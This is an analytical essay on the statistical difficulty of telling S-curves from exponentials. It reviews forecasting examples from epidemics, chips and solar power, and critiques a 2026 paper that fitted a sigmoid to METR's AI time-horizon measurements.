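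*Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* demonstrates this with simulated tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells grown in a laboratory. The simulation took 22 measurements during the first five days of growth. The researchers reduced the noise until these measurements determined the growth rate about as precisely as 21 days of noisier data had. Even so, they could establish only that the spheroid's final size exceeded the largest size observed so far. An analyst looking at the early part of any logistic curve can likewise set only a lower bound on the ceiling.

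### S-curves with different brakes

The calculations so far assume that growth slows in exactly the logistic way. In *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an earlier blog post that led to the paper, Armstrong argues that this assumption hides the larger problem. Many processes grow exponentially at first and then level off, but the damping can take any form that is weak early on and strong near the ceiling. He drew several curves with the same value and slope at one moment but different damping, and they ended up far apart.

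The Richards curve is one such variation. It replaces *y*/*L* in the damping factor with (*y*/*L*)^a, so a larger *a* makes the damping start later and more suddenly. With an exponent of 4, the curve is only 0.006% below its original exponential when that exponential reaches an eighth of the ceiling, whereas the logistic curve is already 11% below. When the exponential reaches half the ceiling, the gaps are 1.5% and 33%. In the extreme case, damping is zero until *y* passes some threshold. Up to that point the curve is identical to an exponential, so no measurements, however accurate, could tell them apart. Sandberg and colleagues make the same point about whole families of S-curves, which even noise-free early data cannot distinguish.

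Switching between two standard S-curves can also change the predicted ceiling enormously. The Gompertz curve, which is the other S-curve that technology forecasters use most, has the formula

y = L e^(−b e^(−ct))

A Gompertz curve, which is also S-shaped, can pass exactly through three points on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1: six doubling times before the inflection point, three before, and the inflection point itself. Between those points the two curves are never more than about 5% apart, yet the Gompertz curve has a ceiling of about 60. If the initial doubling time was four months, the Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point nearly six years after the logistic curve does. The two curves could not be distinguished using data from this period with errors of a factor of two.

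Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, studied how well forecasters can choose a curve by its fit. They sorted 29 models from the literature into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. On simulated data, measures of each model's fit and the stability of its estimates could identify a plausible class more easily than the best single model. Meade and Islam therefore combined the forecasts of several models, and the combinations tended to be more accurate than the individual forecasts. Combining is less useful when the candidates disagree as much as the two curves above, because the average of their ceilings, 1 and 60, is about 30, which matches neither curve.

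### Why fitted inflection points land near the present

Logistic fits to noisy data tend to place the inflection point close to the present, whereas a merely uncertain ceiling would scatter the fitted inflection points over the future. This happens because the logistic equation ties the growth rate to the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is *k*(1 − *y*/*L*), so a rate 20% below the original implies that the series has already reached 20% of its ceiling.

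Random error often produces apparent changes of that size. For six models arriving over a year with the noise assumed above, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.7 doublings a year, or 24% of a pace of three doublings a year. An analyst who saw a 24% drop caused by chance and trusted the logistic equation would put the ceiling at only about four times the current level and the inflection point less than seven months away. If the error made the pace appear to rise instead, the equation would give no ceiling. Logistic fits to a noisy exponential therefore tend to give either no inflection point or one that is close, and when the series keeps growing, the next fit moves the inflection point to a later date.

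Sandberg and colleagues report that S-curves often fit past data very well but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

Modis, who has spent decades fitting S-curves, writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that every fitting program produces a ceiling that is as early and as low as the constraints allow, and that errors in the data make this worse. He recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the points and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even with this correction, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he notes that this was within the expected error.

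Forecasters who draw the curve by judgement can make the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a series of solar power forecasts that each showed new installations levelling off at about the time of the forecast, while actual installations kept growing at the same rate. United Nations projections have similarly kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. Birth rates must stop falling at some point, but that is no reason to expect them to stop in the year of the forecast.

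### Spain's epidemic in March 2020

Epidemics are a good test of how well people can forecast a turning point, since the mechanism is much better understood than that of AI progress and new data arrive every day. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. They used a standard epidemic model and added a group of healthy people in lockdown, whom the infection cannot reach. People enter this group at rate *q* and leave it at rate *p*, so in the long run a share *p*/(*p* + *q*) remains exposed. If *R₀* is the number of people whom each infected person would infect without a lockdown, the epidemic shrinks only if

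R₀ × p / (p + q) < 1

Above that threshold, the lockdown slows the epidemic without stopping it. The growth curve bends downward as people enter lockdown, then settles into a slower exponential. Below the threshold, the curve also bends downward, but it goes on to reach a peak. Castro and colleagues conclude that a bend in the curve does not prove that an epidemic is under control. A logistic curve cannot represent the outcome above the threshold, because logistic growth eventually stops.

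A model fitted to Spain's daily number of active cases from 1 to 29 March matched the past well, but its 95% range of forecasts ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. Only 26% of the fitted versions had the epidemic peaking because of the lockdown. The real peak came around 18 April. The forecast was not exactly wrong, because it assumed that conditions would stay the same, and the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March. But extrapolation is also limited because people respond to a trend while it is happening.

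To find out whether better data would have solved the problem, Castro and colleagues generated noise-free data from the model itself, using settings at which the lockdown fails and each infected person eventually infects about two others. They then refitted the model to the growing phase alone. The fit still gave a 3% chance that the lockdown was succeeding, and it allowed a wide range of future paths. This test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fit gave the right answer a 97% chance, and because the fitting method also estimated the noise level and so still allowed for a little noise that was not there. The test does show how quickly small uncertainties in the parameters grow into large differences in the forecast. In both the real and the simulated data, adding more days did not always narrow the range of forecasts.

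Even three weeks after the peak, the estimated date when Spain would have fewer than 1,000 active cases was uncertain by about three months.

### When a forecast can work

The problem is simplest when the ceiling *L* is known in advance. Then log(*y*/(*L* − *y*)) is a straight line in time, and the analyst can fit the line and find the date it crosses zero, which is the inflection point. Benchmark accuracy, for example, has a ceiling of 100%. If the ECI rises steadily, accuracy follows a logistic curve over time under the formula that relates capability to scores. On a benchmark as steep as FrontierMath, an ECI that rises by 14 points a year would take the best score from 10% to 50% in less than six months. In an epidemic the ceiling cannot exceed the population, and an estimate of *R₀* can lower that limit further. But the ceiling does not determine the form of the damping, and Armstrong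 warns that the turning point can still be very hard to predict. He suggests drawing a pure exponential up to the known ceiling and then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it.

Understanding the mechanism can also make a forecast possible. Modis justifies a logistic curve mainly on the grounds that something well defined is multiplying and competing for a limited resource, although he also accepts a good fit to a large section of the curve. Forecasting from the mechanism requires knowing what the resource is and roughly how much of it there is. Spain's epidemic met this condition but was still hard to forecast, because its parameters were uncertain and it was close to the threshold between two outcomes.

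The most reliable information comes from data past the inflection point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted Richards curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in the Toronto area, which had three turning points. The method could detect them only 5 to 10 days after they happened. For the last one, on 24 May, the estimates changed as follows:

| Data up to | Damping exponent | Estimated final number of cases (interval) |
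|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 3.9 | 223 (200–247) |
| 27 May | 2.4 | 244 (221–268) |
| 29 May | 1.6 | 271 (241–302) |
| 31 May | 2.2 | 253 (244–261) |
| 6 June | 2.6 | 249 (247–250) |

The interval estimated one day after the turning point did not contain the value that later estimates settled on. Within two weeks the final size was almost certain, though the exponent was still changing slightly.

Without a known ceiling, a known mechanism or data from late in the curve, a forecaster can fall back on how long the trend has lasted. Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process nobody understands should last about as long again as it already has. Counting AI's current trend from 2019 gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance (2 in 9) that it ends within two. But the rule counts from the last time the trend changed, and Epoch AI's best estimate for such a change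 is April 2024. Counting from that date, the chance of another change within two years was about 50% as of spring 2026. The rule is a useful check on confident claims that a plateau is near, but its answer depends largely on the starting date the analyst chooses.

### How successive S-curves can look exponential

An exponential trend can also consist of many S-curves, each from a different technology. Suppose each technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one, and a new one takes over every nine years. Each technology levels off, but the best performance available rises tenfold every nine years. On a logarithmic axis, the best performance looks like a staircase around a straight line, and the steps can't be seen if they are small compared with the measurement error.

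Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found a staircase of this kind in the number of transistors per square millimetre on Fairchild and Intel chips between 1959 and 2013. They wrote the density as a sum of logistic curves:

T(t) = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + e^(−rᵢ(t − τᵢ)))

Each wave *i* has its own ceiling *Kᵢ*, growth rate *rᵢ* and inflection point *τᵢ*. The best version had six waves, in which density typically rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly grew for at least three. Tenfold in nine years is one doubling every 33 months, the same pace Burg and Ausubel found by fitting an exponential to the years after 1973. On the Akaike criterion corrected for small samples, where lower is better, the six-wave model scored −46 and a pair of exponentials −26. However, their procedure for finding waves selected specifically for fast growth followed by at least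 four nearly flat years, so it was likely to find some plateaus. *The real cost of sequencing* also describes Moore's law and the growth of hard-drive capacity as overlapping S-curves from successive innovations.

Technologies can also multiply each other's effects. If a new training method makes every model four times as good whatever its size, and another such method arrives each year, then capability quadruples every year even though each method's own contribution levels off. This pace depends on new methods continuing to arrive. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* proves how growth slows when they stop, using the product of *n* logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first all *n* curves are growing, so the product's growth rate is *n* times the initial growth rate of a single curve. Each time a curve passes its inflection point, the product's growth rate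 falls by about one *n*th of its original value, and after the last one the product levels off.

Someone who fits a logistic curve to the latest wave of technology may estimate that wave's ceiling correctly and still be wrong about the overall trend, because data on one technology don't show whether another will replace it. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that short stretches of a noisy exponential often look like S-curves, but that pattern does not hold up in the long run. Its example is optical lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, whose performance appeared to flatten and then improved again.

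In other series, no new technology has replaced the last one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and then ramjets, and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Ramjets reached their limits there, and the record has not moved since because no government or company has wanted to pay for something faster.

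## What happened when S-curves were fitted to measured time horizons?

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and concluded that its inflection point had passed eight months earlier. Within a month, METR had measured a model with a time horizon far above the level where the fitted curve flattened out. The writer Scott Alexander later put the paper first in a list of mistaken S-curves.

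### METR's own comparison of curves

METR had already considered an S-curve in the paper that introduced time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). An appendix compares several curves. An exponential fitted the 12 frontier models with an R² of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit, while a straight line in hours and a hyperbola fitted poorly. The researchers avoided curves with more parameters because, with only 12 points, these would probably fit noise. They note that the early part of the S-shaped logistic curve looks like an exponential. They saw no sign of the trend levelling off, so they considered it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

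The advice about the logistic curve is sound, but the high R² is weaker evidence for an exponential than it looks. The horizons spanned nearly 12 doublings, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3. If the models were spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.96 would still leave them typically about 0.7 doublings from the line. A bend that began with the last two or three models would be hard to distinguish from that scatter.

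### A sigmoid through fifteen models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani object that METR dismissed the alternatives without publishing numbers for most of them. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that set records on METR's original task suite, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They chose the growth rate, inflection point and ceiling that minimized the average squared distance between the curve and the horizons. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025. They interpret every model since o1-preview in September 2024 as lying on the nearly straight middle part of the S-curve.

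They also write that METR had fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. The appendix in the current version of METR's paper gives no date for an inflection point, only an argument that nobody could estimate one.

Ge and colleagues do not report the ceiling, but on a logistic curve it is twice the value at the inflection point. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before the inflection point, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released a month after it. The curve is typically within about 5 minutes of each model's estimate, so its value at the inflection point must be roughly 100 minutes. Its ceiling is therefore about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

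### Why an error of 27 against 340 proves little

The sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27 squared minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes.

Both figures are in-sample, as Ge and colleagues scored each curve on the same AI models they had used to fit it. A sigmoid has a third parameter, its ceiling, and when the ceiling is very high the curve is practically an exponential. A sigmoid fitted to the same points by the same rule can therefore always do at least as well as an exponential, whether or not growth is slowing.

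The two curves were also fitted differently. METR fitted its line by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs by minimising squared errors in minutes, then compared the two in minutes, a measure METR's line had not been fitted to. They acknowledge this in their limitations section and call the comparison "not fair".

Measuring error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing GPT-2's 2-second horizon by a factor of ten adds less than 0.1 squared minutes to the total. Missing GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes by a factor of two adds about 30, and missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by only 10% adds almost 190. A curve that ran 50 minutes below the last two models and matched the other 13 perfectly would have a mean squared error of 333, close to the figure for METR's exponential.

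The sigmoid would look much worse on a logarithmic scale. A curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes that also passes close to o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 gives GPT-4 a horizon of roughly 20 seconds, nearly four doublings too low, and GPT-2 less than a hundredth of a second, more than seven doublings too low. These misses are tiny when measured in minutes. The sigmoid describes the 2024 and 2025 models well but hardly describes the earlier ones, so its inflection point is effectively based on far fewer than 15 models.

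Fitting two curves by different rules had already produced a false result in the opposite direction. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that a hyperbola fits METR's data better than an exponential does. When a commenter refitted the exponential with the post's own procedure, it fit better than the hyperbola, with a total error of 0.107 against 0.141. The refitted exponential doubles about every 137 days, compared with 207 in METR's paper, as one would expect if the procedure gave the most weight to the latest and fastest-growing models.

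### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They propose that a new technology improves very fast at first and then runs out of room, and that AI has recently had two such technologies. One is the base model, which improved as companies trained larger models on more data. The other is reasoning, which companies began to train for explicitly with o1. Overall ability is the product of the two:

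h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here *h* is the time horizon, *b* and *r* are base ability and reasoning ability at the release date *d*, and *γ₁* and *γ₂* are constants. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. The argument for multiplying *b* and *r* is that a good reasoning method helps a strong base model more. Ge and colleagues tried sigmoids, exponentials, and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces) for *b* and *r*.

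| Curve | Mean squared error (squared minutes) |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, both splines | 512 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

They take the gap between 204 and 2,875 as a sign that, within their model, sigmoid growth is more plausible than exponential growth. But the last row undermines the comparison. When *γ₂* is close to zero, the product of exponentials reduces to a single exponential, so if it were fitted to minimize error in minutes, its error couldn't be larger than that of METR's line. Its error is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted the product models to the individual passes and failures, then measured their errors in minutes. The table therefore mostly reflects how much each fitting method differed from the measure used to judge it.

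In the two-sigmoid version, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The second date is exactly a year after the single sigmoid's inflection point, although both fits use the same 15 models. It is also more than six months after the last of those models. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

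Ge and colleagues are more persuasive when they point out, without relying on the fits, that anyone who extends METR's line is implicitly predicting further breakthroughs. Their model can't predict whether another breakthrough is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the field.

It is hard to tell how strong a claim the paper is making. It describes its aim as highlighting the fragility of exponential forecasts, calls continued exponential growth plausible, and says that data alone cannot rule out either possibility. Yet its abstract states that the data does "not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons". The evidence supports the more cautious position, since it shows that a curve with a plateau can be fitted to the recent points, which is also true of many series that kept growing.

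### Four growth shapes that fit equally well

Also in February 2026, a statistical reanalysis on LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a more cautious conclusion from METR's newer suite. It estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, much as the ECI does for models and benchmarks. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes people, though tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The analyst tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Because of the logarithm, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

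| Growth of ability | Parameters | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating (S-curve) | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The four shapes predicted the existing data about equally well. The analyst compared them using a leave-one-out score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities a curve gives to each result when that result is left out of the data. The totals differed by at most about 6 points across many thousands of attempts. The dates in the table are also uncertain. The 95% range for reaching 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 for the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic. The analyst warns that these ranges are too narrow because the calculation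 treats the human times as exact.

Such a score is a weak test of a forecast. When one attempt is left out, the model's other attempts still indicate roughly how able it is, so the shape of the trend has little effect on the prediction. Leaving out every model released after some date, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight curves, would be a stricter test. But none of those curves was an S-curve, so the comparison did not directly test the claim by Ge and colleagues.

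A METR researcher replied to the reanalysis that the curved shapes would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. When the analyst added the older models, the scores differed by at most about 3 points, although a visible kink appeared before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a follow-up, Korenblit represented the kink with two joined straight lines, whose slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14 at the break in early 2024. A method that weights each fit by how much it improves a combined prediction gave the broken line 64% of the weight and the single line 36%. Korenblit describes this as "a lean, not a clear win".

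The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the analyst's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law could fit growth slower or faster than exponential, and the fit favoured faster. That is mild evidence against a slowdown, but it depends on the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The analyst checked this and found little curvature, whereas Nguyen and Fithian later found that difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If they are right, steady progress would carry horizons quickly through that range and more slowly beyond it, which an analyst who looked only at the horizons could mistake for the bend of an S-curve.

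In the saturating curve, ability (roughly the logarithm of the horizon) follows an S-curve, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizon itself. Evidence against their ceiling does not rule out the saturating curve's ceiling, which could lie far above any horizon METR has measured.

### The ceiling and the models that came after

There was already evidence against the 200-minute ceiling when the paper appeared. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 days after the last model in the data set, and its estimated horizon on METR's original suite was about 290 minutes, roughly 45% above the ceiling. METR had published an estimate for the model by January 2026. Given the width of METR's intervals, one such result could be due to chance.

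METR has measured later models' time horizons only on its newer task suite. That suite raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% but Opus 4.5's by only 11%, so no single factor converts horizons from one suite to the other. The adjustment most favorable to Ge and colleagues raises the ceiling by GPT-5's 55%, to about 310 minutes.

| Model | Estimate on the newer suite | Multiple of a 200-minute ceiling | Multiple of a 310-minute ceiling |
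|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | at least 4.8 | at least 3.1 |

Opus 4.5 provides no evidence against the raised ceiling. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above it, but its interval starts at 5 hours, and the lowest of the alternative analyses in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 5 hours 20 minutes, barely over the ceiling. Mythos Preview makes the case against the ceiling much stronger. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but a model that the suite can no longer measure properly is unlikely to have a true horizon near 5 hours. The ceiling is very probably wrong, although the three estimates share some error and so are not independent evidence against it.

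METR's long-run exponential also underestimated the growth in time horizons. At one doubling every 207 days, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the newer suite to about six and a half hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out six months later, but the measured horizon was 12 hours. The base-and-reasoning forecast was also too low, since it stayed close to METR's curve until July 2026. The sigmoid's failure therefore doesn't support the seven-month doubling time that Ge and colleagues were criticising.

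The two-sigmoid forecast of a plateau after July 2026 is harder to check. By then the leading models were too capable for the task suite to measure well, and METR's horizons from longer, more open-ended tasks are not directly comparable with the ones in the fit.

Ge and colleagues kept their argument and presented it as a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract repeats that the inflection point has already passed and that the goal is to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts. It adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate forecasts of AI progress, but mentions none of the models in the table above. The new title claims more than the original paper's statement that data cannot rule out either possibility.

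### "The Sigmoids Won't Save You"

Alexander's reply appeared under that title on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential must end, but objects to people using this fact to dismiss a forecast without saying when the end will come. He puts the paper by Ge and colleagues first in his list of mistaken S-curves, ahead of forecasts of birth rates and solar power, because a chart showed that the next model released was far above their curve.

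This is a fair criticism of that curve, but it is weak evidence about S-curves in general, because a list of mistakes can't show how often people predict a plateau correctly. Some of the trends Alexander discusses did level off. The airspeed record has stood for decades, and he notes that South Korea's birth rate may have flattened last year, while those of Colombia and Chile were still falling. He also treats the fitted curve as a prediction of the likely future. Ge and colleagues said it was not one, though they did publish forecasts running to 2029.

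Alexander then argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims AI will level off before some dangerous point. If they claim to understand the process, they should present a model that covers data-centre construction and the pace of algorithmic progress, and explain where existing forecasts went wrong. If they treat AI as a black box, they should explain why Lindy's law does not apply. Ge and colleagues fall somewhere between the two, because they have a mechanism, the exhaustion of reasoning, but estimate when it will happen only from the shape of the curve.

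### Testing the rule that a trend lasts as long again

Alexander explains the law with two geysers. A sign says that one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other 10 minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else should think an eruption in the next hour very unlikely at the first and quite likely at the second, because there is no reason to have arrived at a special moment in either cycle. In general, suppose that a visitor is equally likely to arrive at any point in a process's lifetime. If the process has already lasted for a time *t*, the chance that it lasts at least *s* longer is

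P = t / (t + s)

For the second geyser, the chance of an eruption within the hour is 60/70, or 86%. Setting *s* equal to *t* gives 50%, so the median remaining life equals the age. Alexander sometimes says "on average", but this distribution's average is infinite, so the rule holds only for the median.

In February 2026, the plateau that Ge and colleagues described was about five months away. The rule gives a 5% chance that the trend would change by then if we count from 2019, as Alexander does, and about an 18% chance if we count from Epoch AI's estimated break in April 2024. Under this rule, a plateau in July was unlikely but possible, which is close to what Ge and colleagues say in the body of their paper.

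It also gives only the probability that the trend will change, which covers both speedups and slowdowns. Someone who applied it at the start of 2024, five years into the trend, would have estimated a one-in-six chance of a change during that year. Epoch AI estimates that the trend did change that year, and that it sped up.

Trends in AI progress change too rarely for anyone to check the rule against them properly. The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough substitute, because it includes 12 completed stays at the top between September 2024 and June 2026. If the rule held, about half the models that had led for a given time would go on to lead for twice as long:

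| Days already in the lead | Models that lasted this long | Of those, models that lasted twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 3 |
| 50 | 6 | 1 |

The rule underestimated how long new leaders would stay ahead and overestimated it for old ones. Companies release frontier models every few weeks, so leads have a typical length, but the rule assumes they don't. The sample is small and a lead is not a trend, but a forecast of AI progress would have the same weakness if the trend depends on something with its own schedule. One candidate Alexander mentions is scaling. Forecasters who study the process in detail expect developers to be able to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years, mainly by building data centres. Anyone who trusts that work should use it instead of the rule, as he recommends.

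The rule also assumes that the trend has not already changed. With METR's usual noise, a halving of the pace would take about 14 months to detect, so in February 2026 the horizons alone could not rule out a slowdown that began in June 2025. An analyst who counted the trend's age from 2019 or 2024 was assuming that growth had not slowed, which Ge and colleagues disputed.
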